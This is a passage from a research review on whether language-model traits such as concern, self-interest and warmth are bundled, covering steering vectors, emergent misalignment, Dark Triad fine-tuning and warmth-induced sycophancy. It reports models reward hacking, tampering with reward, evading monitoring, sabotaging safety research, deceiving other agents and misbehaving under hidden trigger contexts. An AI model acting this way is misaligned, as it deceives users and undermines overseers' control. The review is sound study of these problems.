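*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If some directions have no effect on later layers, infinitely many different vectors have the same effect on the output, at least when steering is weak enough that the output changes in proportion to it. These vectors can form widely different angles with any other vector, so the angle between a concern vector and a self-interest vector can't establish whether the two dispositions are separable.

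In Bhandari and colleagues' table, steering agreeableness moved extraversion by 2.4, while steering extraversion moved agreeableness by 1.3. The angle between the two vectors is the same in both cases, so it can't by itself explain the difference.

Some of the interference may come from overlap in what the trait words mean. A model that offers to help a new neighbour move in sounds both kind and outgoing, so a vector that changed only kindness could still raise both scores.

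Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, added vectors two at a time, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, a small model. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened in 40. Surprisingly, the pairs in which both traits weakened, such as evil and sarcasm, had the most similar vectors on average, with a mean cosine of 0.24.

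Studies of sycophancy show that changing one behaviour can affect some closely related behaviours but not others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that steering a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong had little effect on its tendency to agree with users who are right, or to praise users. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that making models less willing to give in to pressure often made them less willing to change their minds for good reasons, though the strength of this link varied between models and tasks. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for measuring side effects, found that steering towards better moral judgement sometimes increased bias.

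A finding that concern and self-interest are separable in one model would therefore need checking in others.

### When trait directions form

If language models acquire traits by imitating people, as Byrnes believes, trait directions should exist before developers fine-tune a model into an assistant. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), using OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. The researchers looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 of these copies. Before fine-tuning, a model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text.

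The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The directions may form even earlier, because the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. Traits developed at different speeds. The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

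Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant, even though the earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 (an angle of about 73°) with the final vector for the same trait. This is further reason to doubt that the angle between two vectors reliably indicates how similarly they affect behaviour.

Fine-tuning strengthened or weakened the traits but didn't erase their directions. Training the model on pairs of better and worse answers reduced evil and sycophancy the most. The results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from most of its pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

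In OLMo, the directions for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the two traits in related ways. If so, impoliteness and a wish to harm people would be linked inside the model, although one doesn't imply the other in people. The only evidence is that the two vectors, which have thousands of dimensions, followed similar paths in a two-dimensional projection. Nobody has yet traced concern and self-interest in this way, and evil is a poor substitute for self-interest because it includes harming people for its own sake.

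Fully trained assistants tend to show both care and competence. Zeng and colleagues measured 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Without steering, both models scored highly on all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourceful and goal-oriented. They also scored highly on empathy, patience and gentleness. Adding vectors for these traits made little difference because the scores were already high.

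This pattern doesn't show that training for competence produces concern. Developers train assistants to be both helpful and considerate, so the two traits would appear together even if neither affected the other. A better test would subtract the empathy vector and see whether the model also became less resourceful, but Zeng and colleagues only steered towards traits.

### How reliable steering is

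All of these experiments assume that a vector captures the trait in its name. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested this assumption with 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older model. Each test question offered two answers, one of which matched the behaviour. For most behaviours, steering worked on average, but for some it had little effect on many questions or pushed the model towards the opposite answer.

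A steering vector is the average difference across many pairs of examples. Braun found that vectors were more reliable when those differences all pointed in roughly the same direction, and when examples with and without the behaviour formed clearly separate groups along the vector. Otherwise, a single direction was probably too simple to represent the behaviour. Braun also wrote the training prompts in seven different ways, and the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

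When a vector fails, the vector itself may therefore be the problem. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak effect of their self-interest vector to resistance from safety training, but the cause may instead be that one direction represents self-interest poorly. They could check this by measuring how consistent their training examples are with one another.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) steered 50 behaviours and found that as steering increases, a trait first strengthens and then weakens. Two traits could peak at different steering strengths. For example, if agreeableness was already falling while conscientiousness was still rising, the two would look separable at that strength but bundled at a lower one, where both were rising. Experimenters should therefore report side effects at several strengths.

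Vectors may also depend on the character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas, and that these differences affect how well steering works. Most researchers build vectors while the model acts as its usual helpful assistant. A concern vector might work well on the assistant but poorly on the same model when it plays a ruthless negotiator.

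## Fine-tuning on narrow bad conduct and how far it spreads

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, while steering changes it only while it runs, so fine-tuning is closer to the way experience shapes a person. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct often changes a great deal else about it, which we would not expect if its traits were fully separable.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

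Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It told a bored user to look for expired medicines to take, and suggested that someone fed up with their husband hire a hitman. Broad bad conduct that appears after training on narrow bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

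For comparison, the researchers trained other models on secure code. These did not become hostile, so training on code was not in itself the cause. Models trained on flawed code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class about security, did not become hostile either, even though the code was the same. A third set, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without showing the same broad misconduct, while the insecure-code models mostly went on refusing such requests. Because identical code had different effects depending on whether the user wanted it, Betley and colleagues conclude that models pick up the intention the examples seem to imply and carry it into other tasks.

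The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, the most capable model tested but now an old one. This may be because more capable models are better at working out what the 6,000 examples have in common. The effect also appeared in a Qwen model that had never had assistant training, so safety training can't be the whole cause. But that model answered everything in code, so its misconduct was hard to tell apart from the flawed code it had learned to write.

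A selfish model would gain nothing from a user swallowing old pills, so advice to do so looks more like a negative w_other than a high w_self in the two-weight formula. A few answers, such as the one that AIs should rule the world, do suggest a wish for power, but Betley and colleagues describe the misconduct as diffuse and not directed at any goal. Their experiment is good evidence that different kinds of bad conduct are bundled in language models, but much weaker evidence about whether concern for others is bundled with self-interest.

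### Does the model adopt a character?

The most popular explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write the training examples, then plays that character everywhere. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99 that the model is playing a malicious assistant rather than a helpful one. A malicious assistant puts a flaw in its code 80% of the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 10% of the time. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds by eight, so after three of them the odds are 512 to 99, a probability of about 84%. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it equally often and the odds would stay at 1 to 99. Training doesn't actually perform this calculation, but the calculation shows why the request makes such a difference.

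Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects also produces emergent misalignment. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activity before and after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that most affected its misconduct.

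The most powerful of the ten features, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misconduct of the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine concern sarcasm.

The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding it for wrong answers, and this too produced broad misconduct. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the bad character was probably already in the model before this training. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

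GPT-4o seems to have more than one such character, though, so its bad conduct comes in several partly separable bundles. The toxic persona feature led the model to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did increase errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to write about control or violating privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users further harmful advice.

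Losing a good character is also different from acquiring a bad one. The difference is a little like that between toddlers who ignore someone's pain and toddlers who laugh at it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features related to answering questions and giving advice that are less active in misaligned models. Increasing their activity restores good conduct, but reducing it in the original model causes only limited misconduct.

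Wang and colleagues brought the misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that the narrow bad habit can persist after the broader misalignment has mostly gone.

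*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports that misaligned models recovered after a few good examples, but the recovery depended largely on the good and bad examples having answers of different lengths. Once the lengths were matched, the models could be moved back and forth between good and bad conduct repeatedly. The paper also reports only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. Wang and colleagues' result may not have the same problem, but it is worth repeating with answers of matched length.

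### Can a model learn only the narrow trait?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to misbehave in one area and stay decent elsewhere. They found that it could, but only under pressure. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the method, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

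total loss = error on the training examples + λ × drift from the original model.

Drift here is how much the model's predicted words differ from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Soligo and colleagues compared the resulting narrow solution with the general one that ordinary training finds. The general solution needed a smaller change to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was more stable. A little more training without the penalty was enough to make the narrow solution's misconduct spread.

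A toy example shows why this could happen. Suppose training can adjust two settings, a general one, g, and a medical one, m, with these effects:

bad conduct in medicine = 4g + m

bad conduct elsewhere = 4g

The general setting, g, has a larger effect than the medicine-only setting, m, because the model learned a well-developed concept of a malicious adviser in pretraining, but hardly any concept of an adviser who is malicious only about medicine. To match the fine-tuning data, bad conduct in medicine must reach 4. Raising g to 1 is enough to achieve this, while m alone would have to reach 4. Ordinary training moves each setting in proportion to its effect, so it ends with g at 0.94 and m at 0.24. Bad conduct outside medicine is then 3.8, almost as high as in medicine.

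A penalty on change outside medicine would hold g at zero, so m would have to rise to 4. If training then continued without the penalty, on data that require a level of 5, it would again move mostly g, and bad conduct outside medicine would rise from zero to 0.9.

A narrow bad trait is separable from a general one by the definition used here, because researchers can produce the first without the second, though ordinary training doesn't tend to do so. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell, looking for a narrow solution in which the model learned the bad advice without behaving worse elsewhere. No schedule gave noticeably better conduct elsewhere for the same success on the training data. This is fairly weak evidence, because changing the schedule doesn't itself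 favor a narrow solution.

The same team fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, but so did those with the most positive votes, to a lesser degree. An inferred character doesn't easily explain the second result, because a good chemistry answer doesn't imply a malicious author. Some of the spread may therefore come from forgetting, in which any further training weakens what the model learned about good conduct.

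Kaczér and colleagues trained open models on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, using methods meant to stop the bad conduct from spreading. They checked whether each method still let a model learn the narrow bad conduct and harmless new tasks.

| Method | Stops the spread? | Still learns the narrow bad conduct? | Learns harmless tasks? | Stays coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
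| Penalty on drift | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Adding an "evil" persona vector during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Telling the model to be evil during training | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Mixing in random good examples | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixing in selected good examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The drift penalty was calculated on the bad examples themselves, so it discouraged the narrow conduct too. The most successful method selected good answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. A malicious character would be least likely to give these answers, so they make that character a poor fit to the data as a whole. This method requires extra training data, and the models it produced were still only relatively coherent.

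However, a model that passes the usual tests may still have the broad trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the 20% with fish also contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and these went well beyond poisonous recipes.

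Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code looked almost perfectly aligned, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when researchers asked it to format them like code. Models first trained on insecure code alone still showed this effect after further training on 10,000 good examples.

A model's conduct can therefore appear only in certain contexts but include many kinds of behavior when it does. These models seem to have learned two characters and a cue for switching between them. Training on selected good examples might have the same effect, which could be checked by testing Kaczér and colleagues' models with cues from the training data.

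### Cheating on coding tasks

Training a model to write insecure code is artificial, but models often learn to cheat without anyone intending it. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by changing the tests that check its code. Reward hacking is closer to self-interest than giving bad medical advice, because the model is rewarded for it.

Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding problems. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage human oversight, but it showed none of the broad malice that training on bad advice had caused. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that cheating learned in realistic coding training spread more widely, including to sabotage of safety research. They reduced the spread by telling the model during training that the cheating was allowed, a technique called inoculation prompting.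 A model that cheats with permission isn't disobeying anyone, so its behaviour no longer implies a bad character. The same logic applies to Betley and colleagues' experiment in which users asked for flawed code.

Dubiński and colleagues found that an instruction permitting bad conduct during training can itself become a cue for misconduct. They trained models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler, rather than on cheating, with instructions that made the conduct acceptable. The models behaved well without such instructions, but broad misconduct returned when they were given these or harmless instructions of a similar form. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could trigger it. The effect was weaker when the model learned from answers it had written itself or from examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. Betley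 and colleagues had thought that training on the requested flawed code was harmless, but Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 misbehaved after this training when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports another approach, mixing the model's descriptions of itself into the training data. For a GPT-4.1 model trained on unpopular tastes in art, this limited misalignment better than ordinary good examples or inoculation prompting. That fits the idea that the model's picture of its own character matters, although the self-descriptions also increased the amount of training data by up to 50%.

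The most relevant case for self-interest is Hacker-Opus, a large model that Anthropic trained on 80 coding and other environments that the company knew were hackable. According to *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulations, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. But its misconduct was aimed at getting reward for the current task. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode.

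Hacker-Opus is much closer to the ruthless agent Byrnes describes than the GPT-4o model that suggested a hitman. It harms others when it gains by doing so, as an agent with w_other near zero would, and shows no sign of pursuing harm as an end in itself. Its apparent lack of self-preservation fits the objection that instrumental convergence applies only to agents with lasting goals. However, the researchers may have missed some motives, since finding no evidence of self-preservation is only weak evidence of its absence in a model that evades monitoring.

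### Training on Dark Triad questionnaires

In the second half of their study, Lulla and colleagues trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on personality questionnaires instead of harmful tasks. They turned each item into a question and trained the models to give the most Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic answer. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. They then tested the models on a different Dark Triad questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows average scores, with the increase over the original models in brackets.

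| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |

Every model trained on a dark trait scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it had learned, partly because the models already scored highest on it before this training. Psychopathy scores rose the most in every row. Training on any one dark trait raised scores on all three, so the traits were bundled under this training. People's scores on the three traits also correlate, and the models may have learned that pattern from human writing.

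Cognitive empathy did not fall. It was 3.62 in the untrained models, about the same in the Machiavellian ones, and higher in the psychopathic (3.84) and narcissistic ones (4.16). As in Berg and Lulla's steering experiment, the models rated themselves, and a narcissistic model might claim great insight into others whether or not it has any.

Affective empathy fell sharply. This paper and Berg and Lulla's score affective dissonance, or enjoying others' suffering, in opposite directions, and a high score here means less enjoyment. The untrained models scored 4.64 and the Machiavellian ones 2.39. Subtracting each score from 6 puts them on Berg and Lulla's scale, where enjoyment rises from 1.36 to 3.61, about twice the increase that steering produced.

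Fine-tuning also changed the models' choices. Those trained on all three traits together accepted serious harm for little benefit in 44.3% of moral dilemmas, compared with 22.3% before. Given three chances to lie for their own gain at someone else's expense, they told 1.44 lies on average, up from 1.03. Steering had no effect on lying in Berg and Lulla's advice game, but that game may not measure lying. Fine-tuning also changes far more of a model than turning up three features does.

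The rise in lying was modest, and models varied considerably around these averages. The training questions also resemble most of the tests, since both ask for short, fixed answers about what the model thinks or would do. A model might learn to give malicious answers to such questions and still behave normally when a user asks for help with a spreadsheet. Lulla and colleagues also trained "light" models on the opposite answers, which lowered their Dark Triad scores, so the training can move a model in either direction.

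### What models read about their users

A model's conduct can also change when its training examples contain no bad conduct by an assistant. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four sets of news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI. All four sets covered the same 1,625 situations but differed in why people used the AI: to help others, to exploit others, to advance themselves legitimately, or just to finish a task. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-32B on each set.

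The copies trained on articles about exploitative users, called antisocial models, attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. The others included copies trained on articles about people pursuing their own careers, so the models apparently learned to distinguish self-interest from exploitation. Belief in exploitative users rose noticeably even when articles about them made up only 1% of the training text.

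The models also played the investor in a Trust Game, starting with $10. After seeing that a person had exploited ten earlier partners, antisocial models sent $0.08. When a random device with the same record decided how much to return, they sent $7.19. The money at stake for each player was the same in both cases, so neither w_self nor w_other easily explains the difference. The models seem to have been avoiding a person who might cheat them. The gap was much smaller in OLMo, the other model tested, which sent $1.50 with the person and $3.50 with the device.

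A version in which the recipient could give nothing back is a better measure of concern. Prosocial models, which were trained on text about helpful users, gave more to AI users on average, but giving varied so much among the antisocial copies that this is weak evidence. In a separate choice between tasks, antisocial models had almost no preference for work that benefited the user over work that benefited a third party, while the original Qwen clearly preferred to help the user.

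Kumar and colleagues also had five agents fish a shared lake, each told to maximise its own long-term income. The lake holds 100 tons of fish and the remaining stock doubles every month, so five agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. Groups of the original model lasted the full 12 months. When they replaced one agent with an antisocial model, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. In every run the antisocial agent privately planned to mislead the others in its first month.

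This conduct hurt the agent as well as the others. In one run it took 30 tons, planned two catches of 12 while promising to stick to 10, and then took 15 as the lake collapsed. If it caught what it planned, its total was 69 tons. Taking 10 tons a month for a year would have yielded 120. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a patient selfish agent would have cooperated until near the end.

Believing the best of people didn't always improve cooperation either. Groups of only prosocial models lasted the year in just 6 of 15 runs, fewer than groups of the original model, though a single prosocial agent among four originals did little harm.

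The researchers checked whether the antisocial models were just imitating badly behaved assistants described in the articles. Training on a new set of articles with such descriptions suppressed still led to collapse in the lake. Steering the models along a direction for the assistant's persona changed the amounts sent in the trust game by at most $0.09. Models can therefore come to treat people worse because of what they believe about people, and adopting a character doesn't fully explain this.

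### Does good conduct spread too?

If bad conduct spreads because a model infers a bad character, good conduct should spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness, caution and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit to users, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three.

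In a stricter experiment, all the new conversations were about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. This resembles emergent misalignment in reverse, but the training was narrow only in its subject. A model that learns to admit uncertainty about a drug has practised honesty, and many of the other tests measure honesty or cheating. To match the insecure-code experiment, researchers would have to train a single good habit and test whether unrelated virtues improved.

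One comparison in the study bears on whether training for competence also brings concern for others. It used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the beneficial traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved results on seven. Practice at being useful, even in situations that call for good judgement, apparently wasn't enough to produce better conduct.

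The good conduct was also harder to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the score of a model without the training fell by 0.36. But the second model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so long training of any kind might provide the same protection.

Good traits are only weakly correlated across OpenAI's released models. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on many alignment tests for models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of 0.107. An unusually honest model, for example, was only slightly more likely than others to be unusually good at resisting the temptation to cheat. Training can still improve many good traits together.

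## Fine-tuning for warmth and its effect on accuracy

Many developers train chatbots to sound friendly, partly because people use them for advice and company. Warmth is only a manner of expression, so in principle a model could become warmer without changing in other ways. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether this happens.

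The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of feelings. The new replies were supposed to keep the same content. The researchers then used them to fine-tune five models that are now old: two Llama models, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four kinds of question.

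| Questions about | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Fine-tuning for warmth raised error rates by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task, so the relative increase was much larger, at about 60%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tasks.

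In another test, users stated a false belief along with the question. For example, they asked for the capital of France and added that they thought it was London. This misled both versions of each model, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm the false belief.

The warm models made about 7 points more errors even when users stated no belief, so at most about 4 of those 11 points are extra sycophancy. Some of those 4 may come from measuring the effect in percentage points. In Ibrahim and colleagues' main analysis, warmth multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.53, which raises an error rate of 20% to about 28% and one of 40% to about 51%. The original models also make more errors when users state false beliefs, so the same change in odds would add more percentage points there.

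When users said they were sad, the gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap shrank to 5.24 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.

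To check whether fine-tuning itself was the problem, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13.

### Two controls that disagree

Fine-tuning on examples of any tone can make a model worse at tasks those examples don't cover. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this explains most of the loss of accuracy after fine-tuning for warmth. The training conversations are long and varied, while the tests mostly consist of single factual questions.

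The researchers rebuilt the dataset at about ten times its original size and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on several versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another made every reply warm. The table shows the change in each model's score, in percentage points.

| Test | Llama, no change of tone | Llama, warm | Qwen, no change of tone | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, no change of tone | DeepSeek, warm |
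|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Medical knowledge | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Both studies used the last three tests. Averaged over those tests and the three models, training without a change of tone lowered scores by 6.3 points and warm training lowered them by 5.9, so on these figures warmth did no extra harm.

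The comparison has several weaknesses, though. Shi and colleagues used more data and twice the learning rate used for the open models in the earlier study, so their models probably forgot more. They also turned the questions about medicine and common falsehoods into multiple choice. Ibrahim and colleagues had asked for answers in the model's own words, and had found little change on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A warm model may pick the right option from a list but soften or abandon the right answer in conversation.

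Llama's fall in mathematics is also hard to interpret, because its score depends heavily on the prompt. Before it was fine-tuned for warmth, Llama scored 39% with minimal instructions and 65% when told to be warm, perhaps because the longer instructions helped it organise its work. The fall is therefore a poor measure of how fine-tuning changed its mathematical ability.

Neither control isolates the effect of warmth. The control with unchanged tone uses ChatGPT's original replies, while the warm replies are rewrites, so the two sets may differ in quality as well as tone. The cold control avoids this problem but introduces a different tone, and being direct and concise may itself improve accuracy. Suppose forgetting lowers accuracy by 5 points and a cold style raises it by 5. The cold model's accuracy would stay the same, and warmth would account for only 2 points of a 7-point drop in the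 warm model. Llama-70b did improve slightly after cold training, which is consistent with this. Cold GPT-4o was also trained with a lower learning rate than warm GPT-4o, though the open models had the same settings for warm and cold training.

Prompting a model to be warm involves no further training, so forgetting can't explain any loss of accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three original models to be warm, accuracy tended to fall, by up to 14 points for Qwen when users stated false beliefs. The effect was weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-4o-mini, and its trivia score fell from 73% to 62% and its mathematics score from 92% to 85%. Llama's score on medical knowledge fell from 55% to 43%, but its mathematics improved. The trivia test required an exact match with the reference answer, so a chatty reply could lose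 marks for its wording, but this is less of a problem for the multiple-choice medical questions.

These results make it unlikely that mismatched training data is the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues write in their abstract that warmth "is not the root cause", but later accept that both the data and the tone contributed. Warmth probably reduces accuracy somewhat, at least in conversation, but an unknown share of the 7.43 points comes from forgetting. A better control would train on the same replies, paraphrased by GPT-4o without changing their tone, and keep the original amount of training and the original tests.

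The reply also can't show whether warmth increases sycophancy. In its sycophancy test, the three models already sided with the user more than 93% of the time before training, which left little room for an increase.

### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. In one version, GPT-4o made every answer warm. In the other, it matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics and logic, firm for correcting users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

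Most of the earlier losses disappeared, even with uniform warmth. Llama lost 1 point in mathematics and DeepSeek lost none. This supports the view that mismatched data caused much of the earlier loss, although training on questions like those in the test would improve scores with any tone.

Honesty was an exception. The honesty test pressures a model to contradict what it otherwise indicates it believes, for example by asking for an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. A higher score means a more honest model.

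| Model | Before training | Uniform warmth | Adapted tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered the score by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13. This dataset had no neutral version, so some of each drop may come from the training itself rather than the warmth. Comparing uniform warmth with adapted tone is better controlled, because GPT-4o wrote both sets of answers to the same questions.

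The test has only 125 items, so the difference of 0.07 for DeepSeek could easily be chance. The scores are also volatile. Training on the unaltered ChatGPT conversations doubled Qwen's from 0.31 to 0.63. Stronger evidence is that adapted tone beat uniform warmth in all three models here and in all three trained on the larger dataset. However, the adapted examples include firm corrections of users' mistakes, so they teach models to disagree as well as when to be warm. A model that writes a hoax article on request may also just be following instructions, which is not quite the same as lying.

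Uniform warmth matched or beat adapted tone on common falsehoods and medical knowledge in all three models, and it usually produced more empathetic replies.

In a small reinforcement learning experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model mainly for empathy. Its empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points and its mathematics score didn't change. This was a single run, but the pattern resembles the effect of uniform warmth on honesty.

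The reply's evidence on emotional users is mixed. Adding an emotional sentence to medical reasoning questions lowered the original Llama's accuracy from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. The uniformly warm version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%, the opposite of what one would expect from the earlier finding about sad users. But this version had been trained on medical questions, so its smaller drop may have had nothing to do with warmth.

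### Can a model be warm without being sycophantic?

People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to avoid conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that language models learn from human writing to associate warmth with agreement, so training a model to be warmer also makes it agree more. If so, making a model play a more agreeable character should make it more sycophantic.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. They measured each character's agreeableness with a questionnaire, then had users state opinions and ask for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with a correlation of up to 0.87. In the largest model, they agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

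Some of this correlation is built in, because the questionnaire counts a preference for avoiding conflict as part of agreeableness. It also covers sympathy and altruism, and analysing those separately from conflict avoidance would show whether kind characters are sycophantic, or just those who avoid conflict. Playing a character reduced overall agreement in most of the models. Llama agreed with users 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant, but 5% of the time on average when playing a character.

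Steering gave a different result in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026), which tested ready-made steering vectors for various roles on philosophical questions where the user had already given an opinion. Without steering, Gemma 2 27B sided with the user 59.7% of the time. The table shows how steering changed that figure.

| Steered towards | Change in siding with the user (percentage points) |
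|---|---|
| Skeptic | −9.6 |
| Judge | −9.3 |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 |
| Peacekeeper | +1.8 |
| Collaborator | +1.7 |
| Pacifist | +0.3 |
| Random directions (average) | +3.0 |

The three agreeable roles had less effect than random vectors, so making Gemma more like a peacemaker did not reliably make it a flatterer. Qwen 3 32B was a poor test of the same idea because it already sided with users 84% of the time, the Pacifist vector reduced it to repeating itself, and the researchers' tuning procedure resulted in steering it away from the other two roles.

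This is some evidence that an agreeable character and sycophancy are separable, but Kelkar and colleagues did not measure whether the steered model sounded any warmer. If the vector failed to make Gemma friendlier, that could explain why it didn't make Gemma more sycophantic. A peacekeeper may also keep the peace by staying neutral rather than by being warm.

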